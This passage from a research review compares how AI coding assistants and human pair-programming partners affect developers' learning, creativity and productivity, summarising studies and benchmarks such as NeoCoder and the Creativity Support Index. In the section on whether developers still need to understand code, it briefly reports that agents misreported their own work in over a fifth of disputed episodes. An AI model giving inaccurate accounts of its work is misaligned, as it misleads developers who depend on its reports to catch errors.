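Everyone then took a quiz without AI. It had 14 questions, worth 27 points in total, on reading code, finding errors and understanding the ideas behind Trio. Shen and Tamkin left out questions that required writing code, because participants could lose points for small syntax errors that are easy to correct with an assistant or a web search.

The developers with AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%, according to *AI assistance coding skills*, a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that supported the research. The paper also gives the difference as 17%, but its figure of 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant, with an effect size of 0.738. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be due to chance.

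The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the developers without AI had more practice, since they ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, and the AI group a median of one. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them meant learning what the quiz tested.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI users into six patterns:

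| How developers used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
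| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%. The 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, slightly more than the developers who had no AI. This suggests that the assistant didn't prevent learning, but the groups are tiny and people chose their own way of working. Those who asked about concepts may already have been more interested in Trio or better at learning new libraries.

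*How does AI impact skill formation?*, by the software blogger Goedecke, questions whether the study proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as some readers concluded. The study doesn't show that the AI users were slower, and half of those whose pattern of AI use is known learned about as much as people without AI. The developers also received a flat fee and were told to work as fast as possible, so they had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needed it for a job.

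In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check whether people were complying. A study that only asks people not to use AI could underestimate its effect, because some of the comparison group would be using it too.

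### What people remember days later

Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz immediately after the tasks, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the scores predict long-term skill. A later test would separate what people learned from what was still fresh in their minds.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) compared ChatGPT with ordinary web search in an experiment where 55 students did three short exercises in C. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the exercises and the search group 69%. On questions about the exercises, the ChatGPT group scored 41% straight afterwards and 39% two days later, while the search group scored 53% and 52%. Both groups forgot very little, so the students with ChatGPT seem to have taken in less to begin with. The questions covered details of the students' own solutions as well as general programming, so they measured a mixture of understanding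 and skill. The ChatGPT group regarded 45% of the submitted code as their own work, compared with 81% in the search group.

An earlier and longer experiment found no such loss. Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, taught Python to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 over three weeks. The course had 45 tasks in which learners wrote a short program, and 33 of the learners could use OpenAI's Codex model for these. After each one, everyone had to modify a working program by hand. All learners then took two tests without AI, the second a week after the first:

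| Test | With Codex during the course | Without Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs during the course | 80% | 44% |
| Writing programs, first test | 61% | 63% |
| Writing programs, one week later | 59% | 50% |
| Modifying programs, one week later | 48% | 35% |

Only the difference during the course was statistically significant. The higher scores a week later could be due to chance, but there was no sign that Codex harmed learning. Codex seemed to help learners who had done well on a test of basic programming ideas before the course. A week after the course, those who had used Codex scored 86% on writing programs, compared with 63% for those who hadn't. Learners with lower starting scores did about as well with Codex (34%) as without it (36%).

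The design of the course may explain much of the contrast with Shen and Tamkin. The code-modification exercises made every learner work with the program that Codex had just helped to write, and instructors sent back wrong answers with feedback. A developer who only wants to finish a task could skip that step. Kazemitabaar and colleagues acknowledge that the learners may have picked up some of their Python from these exercises. Of the 90 children who started the study, 21 didn't complete it, so the results describe only those who did.

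Studies of other kinds of learning also disagree. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review that separates using an existing skill from forming a new one, describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people. Access to an assistant raised participants' later unassisted scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted a week. People who asked for explanations gained most, while those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains when they no longer had access to it. The review also reports trials with 1,222 participants in which assistance harmed later performance, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. As with the six patterns, people chose how to use the assistant, so it remains uncertain whether their way of using it caused these differences.

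An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning people to different kinds of help. *AI Cosmos* (2026) compares an ordinary LLM, an LLM acting as a teacher, and a system that uses the same model but lets learners run and debug their own code. A week after training, participants solved two new problems that varied or combined the algorithms they had practised. This tests lasting skill better than questions about an old exercise, because remembering the earlier answer isn't enough. The learners who could run and debug code improved most, but each group had fewer than 20 people.

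### Knowledge exchanged with Copilot

Tests measure what people know at the end of a session, but not how they learned it. Welter and colleagues studied how students learn by analysing knowledge-transfer episodes, a method developed for human pairs. They compared six pairs of students with seven students who each worked with Copilot. They randomly assigned the 19 students to the two groups and gave them 45 minutes to complete missing functions in a small password manager written in Python. The pairs talked to each other, while the students with Copilot said their thoughts aloud.

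Welter and colleagues split the original ending "transferred" in two, because someone can accept code without understanding it. In "assimilation", the person understands the explanation and may repeat it in their own words. In "trust", the person accepts the contribution without fully understanding it, as in "If Copilot says so, it'll be right." They kept the original method's three unsuccessful endings (gave up, lost sight and unnecessary), so an episode can end in five ways.

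The pairs averaged 35.0 episodes per session and the Copilot users 18.0. Many of the extra episodes were quick questions that a partner could answer at once. Per person, however, the pairs had only 17.5 episodes, almost the same as the Copilot users. Whether pairing spreads knowledge better therefore depends on whether a team counts sessions or working hours, as with the comparisons of duration and effort, and on how many episodes teach both partners something.

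Episodes ended in trust more than twice as often with Copilot as in human pairs. Human pairs were more likely to keep discussing a problem until the person who had asked was satisfied. They also got distracted and lost sight of the question in about one in eight episodes, which almost never happened with Copilot.

The share of episodes that ended successfully was 12 percentage points higher with Copilot, but the successes include episodes that ended in trust. The share that ended in assimilation did not differ significantly, so the study gives no clear evidence that either kind of partner is better, per episode, at helping developers understand the code.

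Students also learned things from Copilot that they hadn't asked about. Most of them had never used the project's database library, and forgot that a program has to "commit" a change to save it. One of Copilot's suggestions included the missing line, and students who noticed it realised that other functions needed the same line. Still, 84% of the episodes with Copilot were about the code itself. Human partners talked more often about other subjects, such as the programming language and the task.

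The two groups produced different kinds of recording, which makes some of the comparisons doubtful. In a conversation, a new utterance starts whenever the other person speaks, whereas in a monologue it starts only after a pause or a change of subject. This alone could make the pairs' episodes look longer (14.4 utterances on average, compared with 9.4). If a student silently read a suggestion and learned from it, no episode would be recorded. One person labelled all the sessions, although four others checked a sample. The tests on how episodes ended also treat 336 episodes as independent, but they come from only 13 sessions, so one or two very trusting students could account for much of the difference.

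The version of Copilot in this study could only suggest code, and students could ask it a question only by typing a comment in their program and waiting. It couldn't answer the quick questions that partners often asked each other. A modern agent can explain its code and answer follow-up questions, so episodes would probably be more frequent and varied today. Trust could rise or fall, since an agent that explains its code well may help people understand the code or lead them to stop checking it.

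### Do developers still need to understand the code?

A student in the zic-zac-zoe experiment asked "What's the point of learning all this" if AI can build the program. Developers already depend on libraries whose code they have never read. Agents have also improved greatly since GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the models in the two main experiments. A test that takes the agent away may therefore measure an ability that developers rarely need.

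Some of the results support this view. Agent users predicted what a change would do to their game about as well as the students who had written the code, and they were no worse at extending the game. Forgetting which of two equivalent loops a program contains does little harm. Balepur and colleagues accept that finishing quickly may be enough for a personal project.

The comparison with libraries is less convincing for code that matters. A popular library has maintainers and thousands of users who find its faults, while the developer may be the only person who ever looks at an agent's code. Someone has to notice the agent's errors, and in recorded sessions, agents misreported their own work in more than a fifth of the episodes that developers objected to. Shen and Tamkin found the largest loss in the ability to find errors, though they had not planned that comparison.

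How much a developer needs to understand therefore depends on how many of the agent's mistakes its own tests miss, and how much harm those mistakes could do. Someone reviewing a payment system needs to know which parts handle the money and what could make a customer pay twice, even if they can't remember the function names. The comprehension questions test some of this knowledge, but they give equal weight to remembering names.

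Neither experiment measured whether people with less understanding miss more faults in their own programs. The extension task required participants to add features, and the Trio quiz used prepared questions. Researchers could test this by planting a fault in each person's finished program, letting them keep using the agent, and recording whether they notice the fault and how long they take to repair it. If people with low comprehension scores did as well as the others, the case for testing comprehension would be much weaker.

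## How can creativity in assisted programming be measured?

Whether a program is creative is a separate question from whether its developer understands it, and Murillo and D'Angelo described creativity as under-explored in 2023. Researchers usually define creative work as both new and useful. This definition fits code awkwardly. A computer can check whether a program runs, which it must do to be useful, but much good code is deliberately conventional so that colleagues can repair it easily.

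### What software engineers call creative

For *Developer Productivity for Humans*, Inman, D'Angelo and Vasilescu (2024) asked developers at Google to keep a diary for a week, submit screenshots of work they considered creative, and explain their choices in an interview. The developers valued clever reuse of existing code more than originality. One said, "Code shouldn't be creative because it should be reusable." Some disparaged designs they found too clever or original as "snowflake code". They felt creative when they brainstormed with colleagues, explored possible solutions or tidied up old code.

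Suppose a developer realises that a project's date routine can also find overdue invoices, saving her sixty new lines of code. Google's developers would probably call that creative, but a score that rewards unfamiliar code would not count it. Inman and colleagues suggest looking at how researchers measure innovation in science, for example by finding papers that cite an unusual combination of earlier work. A similar measure for software might look for libraries that nobody had used together before.

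Researchers can measure creativity in the finished program, in the process of writing it, or in the person's experience of the tool, and the results may differ. For example, a program can be unusual because the assistant proposed a rare algorithm, even if the person who accepted it contributed no ideas.

### Banning the obvious solution

LLMs tend to solve problems in the most common way, so in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced NeoCoder, a test that rules out common solutions. They had GPT-4 solve each of 199 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, banned one technique it had used, such as a for loop, and asked again, for up to five rounds. Other models then attempt the same problems under the same increasingly restrictive bans.

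Each solution receives a score:

score = valid (1 or 0) × new techniques / all techniques used

A solution is valid if it passes the tests and obeys the bans. A technique is new if none of 30 correct human solutions to the same problem use it. NeoGauge is the average over all problems.

Suppose the test bans `for` loops, and a model uses recursion (a function that calls itself), an `if` statement and a list. The human solutions contain `if` statements and lists but no recursion, so one of the model's three techniques is new. The program passes its tests and scores 1/3. On a second problem, the model writes a valid program using only familiar techniques, which scores 0. On a third, two of its three techniques are new, but the program crashes, so it also scores 0. The NeoGauge for the three problems is the average of these scores, 1/9, or about 11%.

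GPT-4 had the best results in 2024, and they were far lower than that:

| Techniques banned | Valid solutions | New techniques | NeoGauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.2% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 8.1% | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 12.4% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 15.3% | 0.0% |

As the bans accumulated, GPT-4 used more new techniques but wrote fewer valid programs. "New" here means only that none of the 30 human solutions to the same problem used the technique. Recursion counted as new on this problem, although programmers have used it for decades and somebody would probably have used it in a sample of 300 solutions.

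The share of new techniques is misleading without the check for validity. *CreativityPrism* (2025) gives NeoCoder results for 17 models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Fourteen scored zero for validity and the other three about 0.01, yet 11 scored above 0.9 for novelty. Mistral-7B, a small model, had a perfect novelty score and no valid solutions. Some measures of creative writing have a similar weakness. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) examines one of these, perplexity, which is higher when a language model gives the text a low probability. High perplexity is treated as a possible sign of creativity, but a misspelt variable name can also raise it.

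### Distance from a familiar solution

A list of techniques can't distinguish two programs that use the same loops and lists in very different ways. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CreativeBench*, instead calculate how far a program is from a known solution. Their benchmark has 1,308 tasks that combine ideas from different fields, and 551 that ask for another solution under restrictions like NeoCoder's. The creativity score is the average of quality times novelty, where quality is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. Novelty has two parts:

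novelty = (1 − embedding similarity) + (1 − shared sequences / all distinct sequences)

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model calculates for a program, and similar programs should have similar lists. The sequences are all the runs of four characters in the two programs. Wang and colleagues added this part so that a copy with a few small edits would get a low score.

It can also give a high score to a trivial change. `return a + b` and `return b + a` give the same result for two numbers, but they share only 4 of their 14 distinct four-character sequences, so the second part of the formula is 1 − 4/14, or about 0.71. The embedding is supposed to ignore such differences, but it makes up only part of the score.

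The best model in the study, Gemini 3 Pro, solved fewer than 60% of the tasks in each part of the benchmark. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models wrote more correct programs, but their novelty fell or levelled off. Wang and colleagues attribute this to larger models learning common patterns more thoroughly. But the average novelty score includes failed programs, so some of the smaller models' novelty may come from broken code. On a sample of solutions, ranking by creativity score gave results similar to human experts' rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.78.

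### How many different solutions?

Diversity is a property of a set of programs. Each program in the set could be ordinary even if no two were alike. For *DivAlgo*, released in October 2026, Jangra and Muresan (2026) had 24 models write 50 solutions to each of 1,000 contest problems and compared the correct ones with solutions by people. They used the Vendi score, which estimates the number of different solutions in a set:

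Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The λ values are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between every pair of solutions, scaled to add up to 1. In the simplest case, each λ is the share of solutions in one group of identical programs. If two of four programs use one algorithm and two use a completely different one, both shares are 0.5 and the score is 2. If three use the first algorithm and one uses the second, the score falls to about 1.75 because the set is less evenly divided.

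The human solutions scored 14.27 on average, compared with 4.84 for the most diverse model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Pooling all 24 models' solutions raised the score only to 6.69, since the models tended to use whichever approach was more popular among people. Asking for variety worked better than pooling. When Gemma 4 31B had to make each solution different from its previous ones, it reached 70.5% of human diversity in a comparison of 25 solutions each.

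These figures probably exaggerate the difference between a model and a person. The human solutions came from many people, and one programmer solving the same problem 50 times might also become repetitive. A typical problem had only about 25 human solutions, so a score of 14 would mean that more than half used effectively different algorithms. It seems more likely that the score also reflects differences in style. The 24 models included no recent ones from Anthropic or OpenAI, so the results may not apply to the most capable assistants.

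### Similarity depends on the measure

Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs*, show how much these results can depend on the definition of similarity. They collected pairs of programs that are alike in some ways and different in others, and scored them with 13 measures. Four of the measures gave these averages, where 1 means identical:

| Type of pair | Shared text (BLEU) | Embedding (Jina) | Same output | BehaveSim |
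|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar text and result, different steps | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Similar text, different steps and result | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Different text, same steps and result | 0.42 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Different text and steps, same result | 0.16 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

Two route planners illustrate the second row. One always travels to the nearest city and the other to the farthest, but their code differs only in the use of `argmin` or `argmax`. The embedding rates such pairs as almost identical. Quicksort and bubble sort belong in the last row because they use very different steps to put a list in the same order, so they can't be distinguished by checking the output.

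Zhang and Lu's own measure, BehaveSim, compares the sequences of partial answers that two programs produce as they run, such as the partly sorted list after each step of a sort. This comes closer to what people mean by a different algorithm, though it still gives a similarity score of 0.73 to pairs that behave differently. It also needs programs that build up their answers in steps, so it would be little use for comparing two designs for a calendar app.

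### The Creativity Support Index

None of these scores shows whether a tool helps a person to be creative. Cherry and Latulipe (2014), in *Quantifying the Creativity Support of Digital Tools through the Creativity Support Index*, developed a questionnaire for this purpose, modelled on the NASA-TLX. After using a tool, people rate 12 statements from 0 to 10, two for each of six factors. One of the statements about exploration, for example, asks whether it was easy to explore many different ideas. People then see every possible pair of factors, 15 in all, and choose the one that matters more for the task. Each factor's weight is the number of times they chose it:

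index = sum of (total rating × times chosen) / 3

Suppose a developer rates a coding assistant after designing a small game:

| Factor | Total rating (0–20) | Times chosen (0–5) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 16 | 5 | 80 |
| Results worth the effort | 18 | 4 | 72 |
| Expressiveness | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Enjoyment | 14 | 2 | 28 |
| Immersion | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Collaboration | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 218, so the index is 218/3, or about 73 out of 100. The low rating for collaboration doesn't affect the index because the developer never chose that factor. Cherry and Latulipe compare the scale to school grades, with an A above 90 and an F below 50.

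Collaboration is the factor that fits coding assistants worst. Its two statements are about how easily "other people" could work with the user and share ideas, so it's unclear whether the assistant counts. It was also the least stable factor when people used a sketching tool twice, three weeks apart. The correlation between their two ratings was 0.24, compared with 0.64 for the whole index. *AI Drawing Partner* (2025) describes an extended version of the index for work with AI, which adds communication, alignment, agency and partnership.

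The index's six factors may not measure separate things. In *Melete*, Murturi, Yee-King and colleagues analysed 297 responses from 99 students who had designed video game levels with an AI tool. Ratings for enjoyment, exploration and collaboration were strongly correlated (0.86 to 0.92), so students who liked the tool may have given it high marks for everything. Two versions that used ChatGPT to help create the starting pattern scored significantly lower than the version without it, which scored 70. A low score can therefore show that people dislike an AI feature, but not that the levels they made with it were less creative.

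### Twenty programmers with and without Copilot

Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, studied both the process and the programs. They gave 20 students, most of them pursuing a master's degree or PhD, four short Python tasks. Each student did two with GitHub Copilot's chat, running GPT-4.1, and two with no outside help or web search. Half the students started with Copilot. In each condition, one task was algorithmic, with a limit on running time or memory, and the other was to design a system, such as a calendar that handles scheduling conflicts. Saghi and colleagues turned off Copilot's automatic suggestions because, in trial runs, these often supplied a whole solution before people had begun to think.

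The students thought aloud while the researchers recorded them. Every five minutes, a message asked whether they had just had an "aha" moment. The researchers also searched the recordings for signs of these moments, such as being stuck, suddenly realising something and being pleased about it. They counted a creative moment only if both the researcher and the student confirmed it, in an interview afterwards if necessary.

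Copilot improved the correctness of the programs. Reviewers judged the main idea fully correct in 32 of the 40 assisted solutions and 18 of the 40 unassisted ones, and 35 assisted programs ran without errors, compared with 19 unassisted programs. But the assisted programs were longer and scored lower on an automatic measure of maintainability.

Saghi and colleagues report 18 unique ideas both with and without Copilot, although their breakdown by type of task adds up to 19 with it and 20 without. However, solutions to the algorithmic tasks were more alike with Copilot. The average distance between their embeddings was 45% smaller, even after the researchers left out incorrect solutions. There was no significant difference on the design tasks.

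The result for algorithmic tasks comes from few programs. Saghi and colleagues could compare solutions on only two of the four tasks, because the other two each had just one solution in one of the conditions. Their percentages imply that only two students did the first of the remaining tasks with Copilot, so the assisted average for that task is the distance between one pair of programs. The result held when the researchers varied the analysis, but it needs to be tested in a larger experiment. Also, some unassisted solutions were written in plain English or unfinished code. The embedding is meant to ignore such differences, but if it doesn't ignore them completely, two students with the same idea could appear to have different ones.

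The evidence of a change in the process is stronger. With Copilot, students spent significantly less time generating ideas, did so less often, and had significantly fewer creative moments. One student said that having to work alone made him "much more capable of thinking". The assisted sessions were about 19% shorter in total, which may explain part of the difference in creative moments.

The definition of a creative moment matters more. It includes realisations that are neither new nor useful to anyone else. One student, for example, had an "aha" moment when he noticed that he had misread the question. If people usually have to be stuck to have such a moment, an assistant that gets them past obstacles will reduce the count even if their ideas are just as good. Students without Copilot also couldn't look anything up, so they were probably stuck more often than they would be at work. A researcher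 had to agree that each moment occurred, but the feeling of insight was self-reported.

### Which ways of working preserved creativity?

Saghi and colleagues identified four ways of working with Copilot:

| Mode | Who did what | Students | Creative moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementer | The student chose the approach and Copilot wrote the code | 8 | 49 |
| Verifier | The student wrote a solution and Copilot helped to test and debug it | 4 | At least 16 |
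| Brainstormer | Copilot produced the idea and the code, and the student checked them | 3 | 4 |
| Copilot | The student relied on Copilot at every stage | 5 | 7 |

The groups differ in size, so the averages are more informative than the totals. Students averaged about six creative moments each in the implementer mode and at least four in the verifier mode, but fewer than 1.5 in the other two. The implementer mode also had the highest rate of unique ideas, at 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the copilot mode and 0.42 for the brainstormer mode. Creativity seems to depend more on whether the student or Copilot came up with the approach than on who wrote the code, since students in the implementer mode let Copilot write most of their code.

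The students chose these modes themselves, and those who already had more ideas may have had less reason to ask the assistant for any. Some let the assistant do the thinking when a task was hard. Saghi and colleagues therefore treat the benefit of the implementer mode as a hypothesis. An experiment could test it by randomly assigning some people to write down a plan before they can open the chat.

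### Applying these measures to human pairs

The usual measures of pair programming, such as tests passed, hours worked, exam scores and satisfaction, don't show how original a pair's program is. Researchers could apply some of the methods above to pairs with few changes. Partners already talk as they work, so observers could look for new ideas in their conversation without asking anyone to think aloud. The collaboration statements in the Creativity Support Index also suit two people better than a person and an assistant.

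Diversity would need more care, because 20 people in pairs write 10 programs, while 20 people with assistants write 20, and a larger set has more room for different solutions. Researchers would have to compare equal numbers of programs, as Jangra and Muresan did with 25 solutions each. Researchers would also need a rule for counting shared ideas. If Ana suggests sorting a list and Ben realises that this makes the second loop unnecessary, an observer has to decide whether the pair has had one creative moment or two.

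## What happens when human and AI partners are measured in the same way?

Researchers have applied the measures of pair programming to people who work with AI, though nobody seems to have scored human pairs for creativity. In 2023, Ma and colleagues compared research on human pairs with research on AI partners, using four meta-analyses and more than 50 other studies. Their table covers five outcomes (quality, productivity, satisfaction, learning and cost) and five conditions that can affect them (the task, the partners' compatibility, their communication, how they collaborate, and logistics such as scheduling). Every row contains findings for human pairs, but for AI partners all five conditions are blank, and Ma and colleagues found no experiment on cost.

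These gaps support the complaint by Ma and colleagues that studies of AI partners used too narrow a range of measures. The table lists time savings over solo programmers of 29% for human pairs and 55.8% for Copilot, but these figures come from different people doing different tasks, so they don't show that Copilot saves more time than a human partner. Only one study in the table, by Imai, compared Copilot directly with a human partner, and none compared human pairs, people with AI and people working alone in the same study.

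### Counting added and deleted lines

In 2022, Imai had 21 programmers work on a project in three stages, in random order: with Copilot, as the driver in a human pair, and as the navigator. Imai measured productivity by the number of lines they added, and poor quality by the number they deleted in the next stage. With Copilot, they added more lines and later deleted more, so Imai concluded that Copilot increased productivity but produced worse code.

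Imai measured productivity by counting added lines, which Ma and colleagues considered a doubtful measure. Counting deleted lines to measure quality has a related weakness, since people who add more lines have more to delete. Suppose a programmer adds 100 lines with Copilot and later deletes 20, while a human pair adds 50 and deletes 10. By Imai's measures, working with Copilot doubles productivity and halves quality, even though the programmer and the pair each deleted 20% of the lines they added.

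Comparing the share of lines deleted would remove that bias, but it wouldn't show why someone deleted them. A programmer who replaces 60 clumsy lines with 20 clear ones has improved the code. Running the same tests on both programs would have given a fairer comparison.

### A human partner and a scripted agent

*Trade-offs for Substituting a Human with an Agent* (Kuttal, Ong and colleagues, 2021) used a wider range of measures. It compared human partners with PairBuddy, an agent with an animated face and a synthetic voice that could also edit code. Two hidden programmers, rather than an AI system, controlled PairBuddy and chose its replies from a script, a method known as a Wizard of Oz study.

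Nine pairs of students and 14 people with PairBuddy had 40 minutes to finish a tic-tac-toe game in Java. Kuttal and colleagues scored their progress and code quality out of 100, and used a questionnaire to measure how much their confidence in programming changed. They also counted how often someone passed on relevant knowledge or ignored their partner:

| Measure | Human pairs | With PairBuddy |
|---|---|---|
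| Progress | 50.4 | 66.0 |
| Code quality | 89.3 | 98.4 |
| Gain in confidence | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Pieces of knowledge passed on, per session | 84 | 40 |
| Times someone ignored their partner, all sessions | 1 | 22 |

The differences in progress, quality and confidence were not statistically significant, and Kuttal and colleagues concluded that an agent can be an effective partner. But a study this small could easily miss a real difference, and a gap of 16 points in progress would matter to most teachers. The gap in quality means much less because it comes from one pair, who scored 18 after sticking to an ineffective solution for the whole session. The other eight pairs averaged about 98, the same as the people with PairBuddy.

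The groups differed in more than the type of partner. Six of the 14 people with PairBuddy were professional programmers, while all the human pairs were students. The hidden programmers also knew the task well, which an ordinary partner would not.

Kuttal and colleagues report the total knowledge exchanged, but they ran more sessions with PairBuddy than with human pairs, so the averages per session in the table are a fairer comparison. Human pairs exchanged about twice as much, close to the difference Welter and colleagues later found with Copilot. PairBuddy supplied only about 7 of the 40 pieces of knowledge in an average session. Most concerned the code or errors in it, and none concerned the programming language or the editor. When people asked PairBuddy to explain its code, it replied that it wasn't good at logic. A current assistant would do much better on this measure.

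The number of times people ignored their partner is harder to interpret, because ignoring a bad suggestion is sensible. It still suggests that people felt less obliged to respond to PairBuddy, and one participant said that he hadn't considered its feelings. This also had a benefit for another participant, who found mistakes less embarrassing with PairBuddy because she didn't think it was judging her.

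### Who gets the better score?

Three later experiments used real LLMs, and they disagree about whether an AI partner or a human partner leads to better programs.

Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Will Your Next Pair Programming Partner Be Human?*, followed 39 students through six assignments in a web development course. Each student did two assignments with human teammates, two with human teammates and AI, and two with AI alone. The AI tools included ChatGPT and Copilot. A program marked the code by checking its output:

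| Condition | Median score |
|---|---|
| Human teammates and AI | 60.0 |
| Human teammates only | 47.1 |
| One student with AI | 33.3 |

Only the difference between the top and bottom rows was statistically significant. The study gives some evidence that a student with AI benefits from also having a human partner, but it doesn't establish that a human partner is better than an AI one. Even the significant result is uncertain, because the test treated all the scores as independent, although each student contributed several and teammates shared theirs. No students worked alone without AI on any of the six assignments, so the study can't show whether either kind of partner was better than none.

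The human teams also used more student time. Two students working separately with AI would produce two programs, each with a typical score of 33, while the same two working together with AI would produce one with a score of 60. A company would probably prefer the better program, but a teacher also has to consider how much practice each student gets.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI-assisted pair programming on student motivation*, made the three-way comparison that Ma and colleagues had called for. They studied 234 students in a Java course over two academic years, some working in human pairs, some with an AI partner and some alone. The students with AI did better on programming tasks than both other groups.

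Fan and colleagues randomly assigned whole classes, not individual students, to the three conditions, so a better teacher or a more convenient timetable in the AI classes could have affected their results. The AI partner was GPT-3.5 Turbo in the first year and Claude 3 Opus in the second, and they found no significant difference between the two models. But each model was used with different students, so differences between the students could have hidden a difference between the models.

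Gardella, Prather and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Forgettable*, avoided differences between groups by having the same people work with both kinds of partner. Their 22 participants spent 20 minutes with another student and 20 minutes with Copilot, running GPT-4.1, in varying order. Each time, they had four short Python problems from HumanEval, and their instructions were to balance productivity with understanding the code. The score combined finished problems with the share of time left over:

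score = problems finished × (20 + 5 × share of time left)

A pair that finished all four problems with 5 of the 20 minutes left would score 4 × (20 + 5 × 0.25) = 85. The average was 74 with a human partner and 88 with Copilot, a statistically significant difference. The human pairs also used twice as many person-minutes per minute, so comparing effort would favour Copilot even more.

This score mostly reflects what Copilot could do by itself. Gardella and colleagues had checked beforehand that it could solve all eight problems at the first attempt if someone pasted in the instructions. One participant did this and said they "didn't even think about the task". Participants graded their own performance about the same in both conditions, which suggests they recognised how little they had contributed.

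Task difficulty may explain why Lyu and colleagues got a different result. Their students scored poorly with AI alone, which suggests that the tools couldn't do the assignments for them. A human partner can add more when the programmer still has to plan, test and correct the work. If so, a comparison using easy exercises will favour the AI partner however good the collaboration is, and more exercises become easy as models improve.

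### Learning, workload and mood

Gardella and colleagues also measured whether people could solve the problems later without help. A week after the first session, everyone attempted the same eight problems alone. They rated their workload on the NASA-TLX scales after working with each partner, and their mood before and after, on two seven-point scales:

| Measure | Human partner | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
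| Score with the partner | 74 | 88 |
| Score alone, a week later | 72 | 67 |
| Mental demand (0–100) | 43 | 20 |
| Time pressure (0–100) | 50 | 21 |
| Effort (0–100) | 45 | 22 |
| Frustration (0–100) | 17 | 13 |
| Change in how positive they felt | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Change in how energetic they felt | +1.4 | −0.7 |

The differences in the later score and in frustration could easily be due to chance. The other differences in the table were statistically significant.

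Gardella and colleagues also compared how far each person's score fell between the two sessions. It fell by about 3 points for problems first solved with a human partner and by about 22 for those first solved with Copilot. Of the 19-point difference, 14 points come from the higher starting score with Copilot rather than from a loss of learning. Someone who scores 100 because an assistant did the work and then 70 alone has not forgotten more than someone who scores 75 and then 70. The later score is the better measure of what people can do, and there is no clear difference in it between the two kinds of partner.

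"Effort" on the NASA-TLX means how hard someone feels they worked, whereas in studies of pair programming it means person-hours. Lower effort of either kind isn't always better, because although a company usually wants work to take less effort, a student may learn more from a task that takes some effort. Gardella and colleagues suggest that the extra work with a human partner was productive because people enjoyed it more. The later scores are too uncertain to confirm that the extra work also helped them learn.

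The results on mood are also less general than they look, because everyone tried both kinds of partner in one session. People who began with a human partner may have felt flat with Copilot only by comparison. Varying the order should prevent this contrast from favouring either partner overall, but the contrast can still exaggerate the difference between them.

In the larger study by Fan and colleagues, AI and human partners had similar effects on motivation and anxiety. Students with AI were less anxious about programming than students working alone. They were also more motivated, with an effect size of 0.35. If motivation follows a bell curve, the average student with AI was more motivated than about 64% of those working alone.

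Human pairs scored highest for collaboration and "social presence", the sense of being with another person. The social presence result is unsurprising because a human partner is another person. A low score for an assistant shows a real difference in the experience, but not that the student received worse help. Researchers would have to test whether social presence matters by checking if it predicts something else, such as how long students persist with a difficult problem or whether they stay on the course.

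### Few professionals and no coding agents

In *Pair Programming with AI*, Smith (2026) reviewed ten studies of AI partners in education, most of which involved university students. Two of the studies supplied 394 of the 532 participants. Some studies reported better programming skills or more engagement with AI, while others found less engagement and empathy, or a preference for human partners.

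The conditions in these studies need careful labels. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, teams of at least two students who also had AI scored highest, and single students with AI scored lowest. Smith's summary calls these conditions "student-AI pairs" and "solo with AI", so a reader looking for evidence on replacing a human partner could easily conclude the opposite of what the data show.

None of the experiments described here was designed to test a coding agent that plans and carries out a long task, and the only professionals who took part were the six who worked with PairBuddy. The closest evidence is the survey by Ververs and colleagues, which compared how developers rated "togetherness" with agents and with people but didn't measure their work.

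Professionals might get different results because they often work on large, long-running projects, where a colleague may know why an odd piece of code exists. They may also be better at noticing an agent's mistakes. In studies of human pairs, the benefits depended on experience and task complexity, so results from students on short exercises are a poor guide to how much either kind of partner helps professionals.

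### Which measures can researchers share?

Some measures of pair programming work equally well for a person with an assistant, while others need a new definition:

| Measure for human pairs | Equivalent for a person with an assistant |
|---|---|
| Defects and tests passed | The same |
| Elapsed time | The same |
| Each person's score on a later test | The same, without the assistant |
| Effort | Human time plus computing cost |
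| Time spent talking | Time spent prompting, reading answers and checking |
| Role switching | Who proposes, writes and reviews each change |
| Free-riding | Accepting the assistant's work without contributing |
| Cost of matching and scheduling partners | Cost of setting up the tool and learning to use it |
| Knowledge shared across the team | None yet |
| Mutual accountability | None yet |

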